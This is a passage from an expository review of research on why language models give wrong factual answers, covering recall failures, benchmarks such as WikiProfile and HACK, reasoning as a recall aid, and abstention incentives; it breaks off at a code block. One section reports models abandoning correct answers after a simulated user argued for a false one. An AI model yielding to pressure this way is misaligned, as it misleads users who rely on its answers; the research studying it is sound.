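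### HACK: knowledge and certainty

In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) tested whether certainty separates missing facts from stored ones by sorting errors by both the model's certainty and whether it knew the fact. They asked Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B questions from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and Natural Questions, a set of Google searches. Each model gave one greedy answer and five samples at a temperature of 0.5. They counted a fact as known if all six answers were right and as unknown if none were, and dropped the remaining 3% to 5% of questions.

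They then asked the known questions again with different prompts. Some prompts told the model to be accurate, some imitated a hesitant user, and one was a story, full of typos, about a student who only needs to pass a test. Depending on the model, questions and prompts, 4% to 14% of the answers were now wrong. For example, Llama named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal under the original prompt, but the Arctic fox when told to be truthful and accurate.

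The models made many of these errors with high certainty. The researchers measured certainty by the probability of the first token, by its lead over the next most likely token, and by semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the cutoff that best separated errors from correct answers. Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known questions counted as certain, so high certainty in a wrong answer does not show that the model lacks the right one.

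The confident errors were also more likely than other errors to recur across prompt types. For pairs of realistic prompt types, the researchers divided the number of confident errors common to both by the number that occurred in either. When they measured confidence with semantic entropy, this overlap was 13% to 27% on Natural Questions, compared with 4% to 10% for random sets of errors of the same size. Most confident errors still occurred with only one of the two prompt types.

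To check the knowledge labels, Simhi and colleagues shifted the models' internal states in the average direction from wrong answers towards right ones. On trivia questions, this corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known facts, but only 5% to 7% of those on unknown facts. The gap supports the labels, although the known facts were easier to recover because the models had already produced them under another prompt. The corrected "unknown" answers could be lucky guesses or stored facts that six attempts had missed.

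The scheme cannot detect crosstalk strong enough to change the top answer under the standard prompt. The chemist's birthplace could never count as known, because the greedy answer is always Antwerp. Ghent would appear in the five samples only about 9% of the time, so the scheme would class a stored fact as unknown in the other 91% of cases.

### Semantic illusions and confabulations

Kim and colleagues varied the wording of the question as well as the sampling. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on TriviaQA and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. When a model got a question wrong, they tried up to 30 paraphrases of it, several instructions and five sampling settings. None of these changed the weights or added information.

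They call an error a "semantic illusion" if any of these attempts produced the right answer. If none did, and the model never expressed uncertainty, they call it a "confabulation". If none did but the model expressed uncertainty at least once, they put the error in a third category. Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" in almost the opposite way, for errors that vary from sample to sample.

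With answer-only instructions, 62% of the errors were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% were uncertain. With an added instruction that allowed "I don't know", semantic illusions rose slightly to 64%, confabulations fell to 4% and uncertain cases rose to 32%. Most of the confabulations therefore came from models that would express doubt if the prompt allowed it.

The label depends on how many paraphrases the researchers try, but labels from about ten mostly agreed with those from all 30. This makes it less likely that the semantic illusions are just lucky guesses, because independent guesses would keep producing new correct answers as more paraphrases were tried. But paraphrases are not independent draws, since a model may make much the same guesses for each of them.

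Kim and colleagues also checked that the paraphrases did not make the right answer more likely by hinting at it, but the models could still have guessed correctly. For the typical semantic illusion, Llama answered only 13% of paraphrases correctly and Gemma 17%. A model that answered "Ghent" 10% of the time for every Belgian would be right nearly as often when Ghent was the correct answer. Most trivia questions have far more possible answers than this example, so luck probably explains a smaller share of their correct answers, but only a measured guess rate could show how much smaller. Calderon and colleagues found no effect of phrasing in their benchmark, WikiProfile, which is another reason not to assume that a successful paraphrase was a better cue.

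Semantic illusions were much easier to correct than confabulations. Methods based on uncertainty corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected and 4% of the confabulations. Only methods that supplied external knowledge corrected a substantial share of confabulations, about 20%. These results fit the idea that semantic illusions involve stored facts. However, lucky guesses would produce some of the difference in correction rates, because an answer that a model often guesses is more likely to appear when a method changes its output.

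### Facts that disappear during a conversation

The text before a question can also stop a model from recalling a fact it has stored. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) started with facts that a model had recalled correctly under two wordings of the question. A simulated user then argued for one false answer for up to four turns. As soon as the model accepted that answer, the researchers saved the conversation and asked the original question again with the history edited in different ways.

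For Llama 3.2 3B, they compared four versions of 46 such conversations. The final request was always the same and told the model to answer from its own knowledge:

| History before the final question | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 16 of 46 |
| Only the first question and the model's correct answer | 32 of 46 |
| Only the first question and a neutral acknowledgement | 42 of 46 |
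| Nothing | 41 of 46 |

Because the weights did not change, most failures under the full history were failures to produce a stored fact. These failures were not crosstalk in the strict sense, and neither were the errors that Liang and colleagues caused by putting competing codes in the prompt. The effect also varies between models, and for the Qwen and DeepSeek models in the same test, the difference between full and neutral histories was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

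Qwen 3.5 4B accepted the false answer 27 percentage points more often when the false claims were spread over several turns than when they all came in the last one. In a separate set of 47 cases, rewording the final question made no significant difference for Llama, which gave 24 correct answers to the original wording and 29 to a new one.

Such tests can easily misclassify a fact. An earlier run of the 46 full conversations, with different technical settings, gave 7 correct answers instead of 16. A DeepSeek model failed eight questions in a fresh conversation, but three of its answers contained the right name in a full sentence, which the strict grader rejected. Dutta and colleagues describe their results as measurements of access under particular conditions and do not examine how the model stores facts.

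### Which errors end up in the wrong class

Applied to the chemist, each labelling scheme can confuse a stored fact with a missing one:

| What the model has stored | SLiCK | HACK | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weak trace of Ghent, which crosstalk outscores | WeaklyKnown, or Unknown if Ghent never appears | Unknown, or dropped | Semantic illusion if Ghent appears, otherwise confabulation |
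| A trace that only an untested wording activates | Unknown | Unknown | Confabulation |
| A link that runs only from Ghent to the chemist | Unknown | Unknown | Confabulation |
| Nothing, but a guess occasionally hits Ghent | WeaklyKnown | Dropped | Semantic illusion |

The table assumes that the model never expresses uncertainty, which would change the label in the last column.

A correct guess can also make an absent fact look firmly stored. Suppose the model has stored nothing about another Belgian, who was born in Antwerp, but always guesses Antwerp as the birthplace. SLiCK would class that birthplace as HighlyKnown, and HACK would usually count it as known. If a new prompt then changed the guess to Brussels, the error would look like a failure to recall a stored fact.

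The same problem affects real test sets. GPT-2 XL appeared to know 1,209 facts, but Saynova and colleagues judged that only about 478 of them (40%) were likely to reflect exact recall, and they could not rule out random guesses even among those. A guess-rate control is therefore just as necessary when a model answers correctly every time as when it does so occasionally.

More samples would not fix the cue mismatches in the table. A paraphrase of "Where was the chemist born?" still starts from the chemist and asks for a city. If the model stored the link only from Ghent to the chemist, all 30 paraphrases could fail while a question starting from Ghent succeeded.

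## Original contexts, multiple choice and reasoning as aids to recall

Rewording a question gives a model little new information. Researchers have tried three stronger aids: the passage where the fact probably first appeared in the model's training data, a list of possible answers, and a chance to reason before answering. Suppose a model that names Antwerp as the chemist's birthplace switches to Ghent after reading the start of the chemist's Wikipedia article. If that text neither states the answer nor lets the model infer it, the weights must hold some trace of the fact.

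It is hard to be sure that a passage doesn't give the answer away. An article that says the chemist went to school in Ghent makes Ghent a good guess, even for a model that never stored the birthplace. One control is to give the model similar passages about invented people, whom it cannot have read about. If it names the right city for 15% of the invented people and 90% of the real ones, it probably stored the birthplaces of about (90 − 15) / (100 − 15), or 88%, of the real ones.

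### An early attempt with GPT-3.5

Zheng, Huang and Chang (2023), in *Why Does ChatGPT Fall Short in Providing Truthful Answers?*, gave GPT-3.5 200 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions often combine two facts. The model got 70 wrong, and they attributed 46 of those errors to missing or wrong facts. For these, they asked about the necessary facts one at a time and then repeated the original question in the same conversation. If the model then answered correctly, as it did in 6 of the 46 cases, they called the error a recall failure. They attributed the other 40 to facts the model had not memorised.

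One of their examples shows how this test can mislead. When asked which event ended the period in which the artist Chang Ucchin was born in Korea, GPT-3.5 first requested more information. It was then asked for Chang's date of birth and said 1891. After that it gave the right answer, the end of World War II, on the grounds that Korea had been under Japanese rule. But Japan annexed Korea only in 1910, so the answer doesn't follow from the date, and the extra exchange helped without supplying the missing fact.

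In a second experiment, on 500 other HotpotQA questions, Zheng and colleagues added text that did not contain the necessary facts. Accuracy rose from 58% to 65% when they added the opening sentences of the relevant Wikipedia articles. Random sentences from the same articles lowered it to 55%, so having more text about the entity does not by itself explain the gain.

### Two tests of storage, four of recall

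Calderon and colleagues built a much larger test, WikiProfile, from 2,150 facts in Wikipedia introductions. Each fact comes with ten tasks. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again:

| Tasks | What the model sees | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | The original passage, cut off just before the bassist's name | Bobby Paterson |
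| Question in context | The same passage, ending in a question about the bassist | Bobby Paterson |
| Direct question, in two wordings | Who was the bassist that formed Love and Money with them? | Bobby Paterson |
| Reversed question, in two wordings | Which band did Bobby Paterson form with them? | Love and Money |
| Multiple choice, four versions | Each of the four questions above, with four options | One of the options |

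Thirteen models from five families did every task eight times, both with and without reasoning, which produced about 4.5 million responses. Gemini 2.5 Pro, itself one of the 13 models, marked them. The grade for a task is the share of correct responses, leaving out those that were only partly right or impossible to judge:

```
grade   = correct / (correct + incorrect)
encoded:  grade above 0.5 on at least one of the two passage tasks
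known:    grade above 0.5 on all four direct and reversed questions
```

The researchers always tested encoding without reasoning, so that a model could not work out the answer step by step. They tested knowledge both ways, which sorts the facts into five profiles. The shares for three of the models are as follows:

| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
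| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with reasoning | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% |
| Direct recall | Yes | Without reasoning | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with reasoning | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encode 98% and 95% of the facts, but without reasoning they fail to recall 26% and 34%. With reasoning, they still fail to recall 11% and 12%. By this measure, most of their errors on WikiProfile concern facts they have stored.

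Calderon and colleagues conclude that making a model larger improves what it stores but not necessarily what it can recall. In the Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fall from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while recall failures rise from 13% to 32%. But part of that rise occurs because only encoded facts can count as recall failures, and larger models encode more facts. The smallest Gemma model recalls only about 6% of the facts it encodes without reasoning, and the largest recalls about 47%. Size therefore seems to help recall a great deal, as expected if larger models have less crosstalk or stronger traces.

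### Rare facts

Storage and recall differ most for rare facts. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed and most-viewed fifths of their Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of 5 points. Without reasoning, it recalled 63.3% of the encoded rare facts and 84.6% of the encoded popular ones, a gap of 21 points.

On these figures, about 35% of the rare facts are stored but not recalled directly, and under 6% are not stored. This complicates the earlier advice, based on older and smaller models, to suspect missing knowledge first when a model is wrong about an obscure person. If the chemist has a Wikipedia article and the model is as strong as Gemini 3 Pro, a recall failure is the better first guess. WikiProfile doesn't help with a chemist who appears only in a local newspaper, because even its rare facts come from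 an encyclopedia that developers probably include in training.

Rare facts could be hard to recall for either of two reasons. A fact with few mentions leaves a weaker trace, which crosstalk can more easily overwhelm. It has probably also appeared in fewer wordings, and Liang and colleagues found that codes taught with a single phrasing could not be recalled from any other.

### Reversed questions

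The earlier example of Oasis and the Boardwalk club shows one-way recall, which researchers call the reversal curse. In WikiProfile, 12 of the 13 models did worse on reversed questions than on direct ones. GPT-5, for example, recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded when asked direct questions and 74% when asked reversed ones.

With multiple choice, reversed questions were no longer harder than direct ones. They were easier for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. In an August 2026 summary of the work, Calderon and colleagues distinguish recall (retrieving a fact without external cues) from recognition (picking it out from alternatives). They argue that if models can recognise the answer to a reversed question, the link in that direction is not simply missing.

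The result has another possible explanation. When "Love and Money" is one of the options, the model can start from the band and look up its bassist, the direction in which it learned the fact. It can do the same for the other options and pick the band that fits Bobby Paterson, so it needs only a link from the band to the bassist. Likewise, a model with a one-way link from Ghent to the chemist could pass a multiple-choice question about the chemist's birthplace, because Ghent would be among the options. Recognition is still good evidence that the weights store the fact in some form, but it does not establish a link in both directions.

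A model can also do better on multiple choice by eliminating options. The reversed question about Bobby Paterson asks which band he formed with former members of Friends Again. The options are Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue, so the question rules out Friends Again. A model that guesses evenly among four options has a 3% chance of getting at least five of eight tries right. If it can rule out two options, its chance rises to 36%. Luck would matter even more if the model consistently preferred one option, because all eight guesses could then be right together.

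### Is the gap real?

The definitions produce some of the gap between encoding and knowledge. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tasks, but as known only if it passes all four. If a model had an independent 80% chance of passing each task, it would encode 1 − 0.2² = 96% of the facts and know only 0.8⁴ = 41% of them, even though all the tasks were equally hard.

Real results are not independent, especially for two wordings of the same question, so the effect is smaller than this. The breakdown of the errors gives a better estimate. For about half of the encoded facts that Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall without reasoning, it got only the reversed questions wrong. If only direct questions counted, recall failures would fall from 26% of all facts to about 13% for Gemini 3 Pro, and from 34% to about 16% for GPT-5. These lower rates are a fairer comparison with the passage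 tasks, which also ask for the direct answer.

The passages may still give the answers away. Calderon and colleagues told the model that selected the facts to reject answers that the text makes obvious, such as the country of an airline based in Johannesburg. This seems to have mostly worked, since Gemma 3 1B passed a passage task for only 14% of the facts, so the typical passage does not make its answer obvious to every model. However, a stronger model can make better use of faint clues.

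Encoding remained close to saturation in the strongest models when the researchers raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.99. Nearly every response had to be right to meet the higher threshold, so occasional lucky guesses can't be the main explanation. But a model could still meet it by inferring the answer from the passage each time. Passages about events after the model's training would be a better test for inference. If the model completed many of those correctly, the 95% to 98% figure for encoding would be too high.

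Calderon and colleagues found no detectable difference in success rates between questions close to the original text and more natural rewordings. None of 104 comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing. Wording could still affect whether a model recalls a particular fact, because the average stays the same if rewording fixes 5% of the answers and breaks another 5%. The result is therefore compatible with the many errors that Kim and colleagues corrected by paraphrasing. Kim and colleagues also counted a single correct answer among many attempts as a success, whereas WikiProfile requires a majority.

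### Why reasoning helps

Reasoning recovered a much larger share of the facts that passed the encoding test than of those that failed it. Models trained to reason recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that they had not recalled directly, but only 5% to 20% of the unencoded ones. For GPT-5, the figures were about 64% and 17%, although the second is based on only about 100 facts. Reasoning also helped most where recall was weakest, raising GPT-5's recall by 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones.

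Calderon and colleagues found that correct answers became more consistent with reasoning. If reasoning only produced more varied guesses, answers to the same question should have become less consistent. The researchers acknowledge that inference could explain part of the difference between encoded and unencoded facts, because a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it.

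*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly what reasoning contributes. It used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, which can each run with or without reasoning on the same weights. The 2,000 questions came from SimpleQA Verified and from four EntityQuestions relations with many possible answers, such as the author of a book or a person's spouse.

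They drew 100 answers to each question and calculated the chance that at least one of *k* answers would be right. Reasoning raised this chance for every model and question set, and nearly doubled it at large *k* in some cases, such as Qwen on SimpleQA Verified. Questions that needed several steps did not benefit more than simple ones, so the gain probably did not come from breaking problems down.

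On its own, this measure is weak evidence of storage, because a model that is guessing has many chances to be right in 100 tries. In one of the paper's examples, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to give the year the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. It gave 2019 without reasoning and 2018, the correct year, with reasoning. A slightly different guess could also explain that change.

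The controls are more convincing. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. This text contains no information about the question, so it cannot reveal the answer. Accuracy on single answers still rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Writing the sentence once helped less, which suggests that the model used the extra positions for computation.

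On SimpleQA Verified, results improved with up to about 2,000 tokens of filler, then declined as more was added. Filler never matched real reasoning on a summary measure that gives more weight to large numbers of samples, so the rest of reasoning's benefit had to come from what the model wrote.

To test this, the researchers extracted the facts the model had mentioned while reasoning. They removed any that repeated the question or identified the answer, then gave the remaining list to the same model with reasoning switched off. The list helped much more than filler of the same length. It still helped, though less, when they removed every mention of the correct answer, including those unconnected to the question.

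In one case, the model wrongly named Jitari Malla as the tenth king of Nepal. After reading a list of the first nine, it correctly named Birendra. When filler text replaced the list, it named the seventh king. The list may have cued the tenth name, but it also ruled out nine wrong answers. Either way, the model must have stored the name Birendra, but it could have reached the answer by elimination without having stored that he was the tenth king.

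Facts recalled during reasoning can also be false. On EntityQuestions, 71% of answers were right when every checkable fact was true, compared with 32% when at least one was false. Hard questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but a gap remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question. If the model falsely recalled that the chemist grew up in Antwerp, reasoning might make it more likely to give the wrong birthplace.

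Failing to recall a fact with reasoning does not prove that the model lacks it, either. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models with and without an explicit instruction to think step by step. It concluded that reasoning models do not, by default, reason in the way that best helps recall, and that further training can improve this. Better reasoning may therefore recover some of the 11% to 12% of facts that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 could not recall at all.

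### Crosstalk or cue mismatch

None of these aids identifies what blocked the answer. In the linear associative memory, a passage could help in either of two ways. It could make the lookup more specific, so that the chemist's key overlaps less with the key of the similar chemist from Antwerp. Or it could bring the lookup closer to the key under which the model stored the fact. Using strengths like those in the earlier examples, and a guessing habit that gives Antwerp 0.6 in the second case, the scores might be:

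| Cause of the error | Ghent / Antwerp, question alone | Ghent / Antwerp, with the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Crosstalk | 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.4 / 0.3 |
| Cue mismatch | 0.2 / 0.6 | 1.0 / 0.6 |

In both cases the model answers Antwerp to the question and Ghent after the passage, so WikiProfile would class the birthplace as a recall failure. Its grades don't record whether a wrong answer belonged to a similar entity. To separate the causes, researchers could first check whether wrong answers to the plain questions belong to similar entities more often than chance and common guesses predict. They could also measure whether the passage raises Ghent's score or lowers Antwerp's, relative to the scores of other cities. Researchers could make the second measurement on the Gemma models, whose weights are public.

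Reversed questions look most like cue mismatch, because the model has learned the fact in the opposite direction. Even there, a stronger signal for a similar band may override a weak signal for the right one. In the Nepal example, both wrong answers were names of other kings, which crosstalk would predict, but sensible guessing would also produce such answers.

### Right about each scientist, wrong about the pair

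Hu and colleagues' test of similar scientists does specify a competitor, because each question names two candidates and includes a fact that rules one of them out. In the paper's example, the model must choose between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein, and the description mentions a physicist who did not formulate special relativity. The researchers also asked a separate question about that fact for each candidate. If a model answers both of these questions correctly but still picks the wrong scientist, it has probably stored the knowledge it needed.

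| Model | Errors, less reasoning | Of these, both facts right | Errors, more reasoning | Of these, both facts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 61% | 6.2% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2% | 55% | 10.6% | 45% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% | 58% | 10.3% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% | 78% | 3.2% | 80% |

In most of these settings, more than half of the errors occurred even though the model had answered both separate questions correctly. No model had answered both incorrectly in more than 5.5% of its errors. More reasoning helped Claude and DeepSeek a lot, GPT only slightly and Gemini not at all. Gemini's low error rate may understate how often it errs, because a Gemini model helped write the questions.

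The models still chose the wrong scientist less often when they had both facts right. With less reasoning, GPT-5.2 chose wrongly on 8% of those questions and 35% of the rest. The difference was much smaller for DeepSeek, at 34% and 41%. Guessing at random between the two names would be wrong 50% of the time.

When Hu and colleagues put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, the models made no errors in six of the eight settings, and the highest error rate was 3.4%. The models could therefore make the comparison, and their errors without the profiles came mainly from failing to retrieve and use the decisive facts, not from misunderstanding the description or its negations.

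Hu and colleagues suggest that the errors occur because particular associations, such as the one between Einstein and relativity, outweigh the decisive fact. A general preference for famous names does not explain the errors, since every model had a lower error rate on the 61% of questions where the wrong candidate was the more famous of the two than on the rest. Hu and colleagues describe their evidence as behavioural. They did not measure how often the associations occur in the training data or how strongly they affect the models internally.

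This comes closer to showing competition than WikiProfile does, because models that could supply the facts separately failed when two similar people were involved. But the prompt named the competitor, so, as with the conflicting codes in Liang and colleagues' experiment, a model that chooses the wrong scientist here might never retrieve that person when answering an open question.

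## Abstention and made-up entities as tests for guessing

A model that names Antwerp as the chemist's birthplace could have answered "I don't know" instead. Two tests for guessing use this option. The first penalizes wrong answers more heavily and checks which errors become abstentions. The second asks the same question about invented people, about whom the model cannot have stored anything, and counts how often it still names Antwerp.

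### Why models learn to guess

Adam Kalai and his colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

They trace such guesses to two stages of training. The first is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. If the text never mentions a person's birthday, the best prediction spreads the probability evenly over all 365 dates, so an answer drawn from it is wrong 364 times in 365. The share of facts that occur exactly once in the text can be used to estimate how much is missing, much as ecologists use the number of species seen once to help estimate how many they have not seen. If 20% of birthday facts occur only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

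Behind this estimate is a more general bound, which links producing true answers to recognising them:

```
error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid answers / wrong answers) − δ
```

The misclassification rate is the error rate of a judge built from the model itself, measured on a test set of half true answers and half random false ones. The judge accepts an answer if the model gives it a probability above 1 divided by the number of wrong answers. For an unseen birthday, that cutoff is 1/364. The model gives every date a probability of 1/365, so the judge rejects them all and is wrong about the true half. The bound is then 2 × 0.5 − 1/364 − 0, or 99.7%.

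The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is at that cutoff, and pretraining keeps it small. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but its δ would be large. Kalai and colleagues therefore argue that hallucination is inevitable only for models with no training beyond pretraining.

The birthday estimate applies to facts the model never stored, so it does not cover every kind of error. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that models often invent references to publications, even though such references usually occur many times in the training text. They suggest that a neural network may be a less reliable store than a database. If so, crosstalk could cause some of these errors.

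The second stage is everything after pretraining, when developers select and adjust models partly by their test scores. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, and under its instructions an abstention could score 3 or 4 and an answer with factual errors 5 or 6.

### The price of a wrong answer

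Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and an error costs *k* points. A model that is right with probability *p* can expect

```
p − k(1 − p)
```

points from answering. This is above 0 when *p* exceeds *k*/(1 + *k*). With *k* = 0, the threshold is 0, so even a guess with a 2% chance of being right is worth making. With *k* = 3, the threshold is 75%. A guess at the chemist's birthplace with a 20% chance of being right would earn 0.2 points on average in the first case and lose 2.2 in the second.

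Kalai and colleagues propose putting the scoring rule in the question, so that a model can adjust to it. Their 2026 experiments show how much one sentence can change. They gave two OpenAI models the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, first without any scoring rule and then with a statement that only correct answers earn credit, so the model should make its best guess:

| Model and instruction | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
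|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, no rule | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, no rule | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Without a rule about when to abstain, o4-mini makes nearly four times as many errors as GPT-5-mini. When both have to guess, the difference almost disappears. Most of the original gap therefore came from o4-mini answering more often, not from it missing more facts.

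### Incentives or architecture

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject this account. They argue that a transformer learns which words occur together and has no separate access to the world. It must always produce a next token, so it can only guess. In their view, its probabilities reflect how much precedent the training text offers, not whether a statement is true. Where the text is sparse, the model fills the gap with something plausible. Rewards may change the style of its output, but the model has no internal basis for deciding when to abstain. It learns to produce "I don't know" in certain contexts, as it does any other sequence of words.

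Much of this is compatible with the incentive argument. Both sides expect a purely pretrained model to invent facts, and abstention requires only a learned sequence of words. They disagree about whether a model can produce that sequence in the right places.

GPT-5-mini's results suggest that it can tell, at least roughly, which questions it is likely to get right. Without a scoring rule, it was right on about 43% of the questions it chose to answer. Assuming it kept those answers when told to guess, it was right on only about 9% of the questions it had previously declined. A model with no internal basis for abstaining would have done about equally well on both groups.

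Ackermann and Emanuilov's evidence comes from a "Licensing Oracle", an external program that checks each answer against a structured set of facts and forces the model to abstain if the check fails. They report that it blocked every false answer in their tests. But a reliable database can block errors whatever their cause, so this result does not show that changing the rewards would fail. It does support their weaker claim that a model cannot detect all its own errors, since some wrong answers have as much internal support as correct ones.

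### When a familiar name triggers an answer

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) gives a more specific account of when models abstain, based on tracing features inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features are directions in the model's hidden states that correspond to recognisable concepts. The paper reports that features for declining to answer are active by default, and that other features suppress them when a name is familiar. The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked the same about Michael Batkin, an invented person. When the researchers artificially activated the features for familiar names, the model gave Batkin a sport too.

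This mechanism can fail when the name is familiar but the fact is not. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. The chemist's name might be just familiar enough to switch off the tendency to decline, even though the weights do not store the chemist's birthplace. That would explain why the model gives an answer, but not why the answer is Antwerp, which could still come from a guess or from crosstalk.

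In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) found similar features for known and unknown entities in Gemma 2 2B, and could change whether the model declined to answer by manipulating them. An informal follow-up used the base version of that model. Boosting thousands of features from the Jordan prompt raised the probability the model gave to "basketball" for Batkin from 3.4% to 12.5%. But those features presumably included information about basketball, so this does not isolate the effect of familiarity. Removing them from the Jordan prompt lowered the probability of "basketball" by about 30 percentage points, but so did removing the same number of random features. The base model also has no habit of declining, so the follow-up could not test whether the features affect declining, which matters most here.

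### Errors that turn into abstentions

If the chemist's model switches from "Antwerp" to "I don't know" when errors are penalized more heavily, it was able to withhold the answer. It may still have stored Ghent.

The worked example from associative-memory theory shows why. Suppose the model treats Antwerp's probability there as its confidence and an error costs 3 points. With and without a weak trace of Ghent, answering would then earn:

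```
trace stored:  0.73 − 3 × 0.27  =  −0.08   →  abstain
no trace:      0.80 − 3 × 0.20  =  +0.20   →  answer Antwerp
```

Here the model abstains only if it *has* stored the fact, because the trace lowers the probability of Antwerp. Other numbers could reverse the result, but abstention cannot be used to test for missing knowledge.

The SimpleQA results support the same conclusion. GPT-5-mini's share of correct answers rose by 5.8 percentage points when it had to guess. If its earlier answers stayed the same, the gain came entirely from questions it would otherwise have declined. Some of these correct answers were probably lucky, but names and dates are hard to guess by chance, so others may well reflect weak traces. Some of the errors that Kim and colleagues turned into expressions of doubt may also reflect weak traces.

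An error that persists under the penalty also has several possible causes. Crosstalk or a false statement in the training text can make a wrong answer look certain, or the model may follow the scoring rule badly. Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with stated scoring rules equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. All four abstained more as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 their scores were negative, so they would have scored higher by never answering. With a penalty of 3, a negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers given were right.

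Comparing two answers to the same question is a more direct way to decide when to abstain. Kalai and colleagues had each model answer twice and abstain if it judged the two answers inconsistent. Compared with its scores under no stated rule, GPT-5's errors fell from about 44% of questions to 14%, while its correct answers fell from 49% to 42%. The model therefore withheld some facts it could produce, and it still answered wrongly when it made the same error both times.

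Testing several penalties is more informative than testing one. If the model still answers "Antwerp" at a penalty of 1 but abstains at a penalty of 3, it is behaving as if its confidence were between 50% and 75%. Researchers could then check whether the errors that disappear at low penalties also look like guesses by other measures, such as whether the model gives the same city for invented people.

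### Asking about people who do not exist

An invented person is a fair control for the chemist only if they have the same type of name and the same profession, and the question is worded the same way. The researcher also has to check that no real person has that name.

The familiar-name mechanism causes a problem, because a model will decline more often for names it has never seen. Suppose a researcher asks about 100 real chemists born in Ghent and 100 invented Belgian chemists, with and without an instruction to guess:

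| People and instruction | Antwerp | Ghent | Another city | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real, free to decline | 45 | 20 | 15 | 20 |
| Invented, free to decline | 15 | 5 | 10 | 70 |
| Real, told to guess | 50 | 22 | 28 | 0 |
| Invented, told to guess | 48 | 15 | 37 | 0 |

In the first two rows, Antwerp is three times as common for real chemists as for made-up ones, almost entirely because the model is more willing to answer about real chemists. When it has to name a city, as in the last two rows, it names Antwerp for nearly half of the Belgian chemists, about equally often in both groups. Without the last two rows, the earlier difference could be mistaken for interference from facts tied to the real chemists' names. Ghent is still somewhat more common for the real chemists, which could reflect traces of their birthplaces, but with 100 people in each group, a gap of 22 to 15 could easily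 be chance.

If the model had still answered "Antwerp" much more often for the real chemists than for the made-up ones, guessing from a name and profession would not have fully explained the difference. The extra errors might have come from crosstalk, from false statements in the training text, or from guesses based on other information the model has stored about these people, such as a job in Antwerp.

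Equal rates do not rule out crosstalk either. An invented person's key can overlap with that of a real person with a similar name, and the model may then give the real person's answer. This probably happened with some of the codes in Liang and colleagues' experiment. The control therefore estimates how often a wrong city appears when the model has stored no fact about the person, whether the city comes from a guessing habit or from other people's facts. Even if the model names Antwerp just as often for invented chemists, it may still have stored Ghent for the real one, but too weakly to overcome the habit.

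A second control could use a familiar name but ask for a fact that no text records, such as the street where a well-known chemist's first landlord was born. If the model gave a specific answer, that would show that a familiar name alone can trigger a guess.

Existing benchmarks with invented entities mostly measure whether a model refrains from guessing. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) tests 14 models on 3,000 new questions, divided equally among invented entities, events after a model's training, very obscure facts and details missing from a supplied document. The models had no search tools and could not reason before answering. Their combined scores for restraint and well-calibrated confidence ranged from 0.31 to 0.81. Nearly all the models could find information that a document did contain, so differences in reading ability cannot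 explain this range. But the combined score mixes four kinds of question, so it cannot replace a measured guess rate for one relation, such as birthplaces.

### The same ignorance, different error counts

Current models differ enormously in how often they answer when they should not. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its "hallucination rate" leaves out the questions a model gets right:

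```
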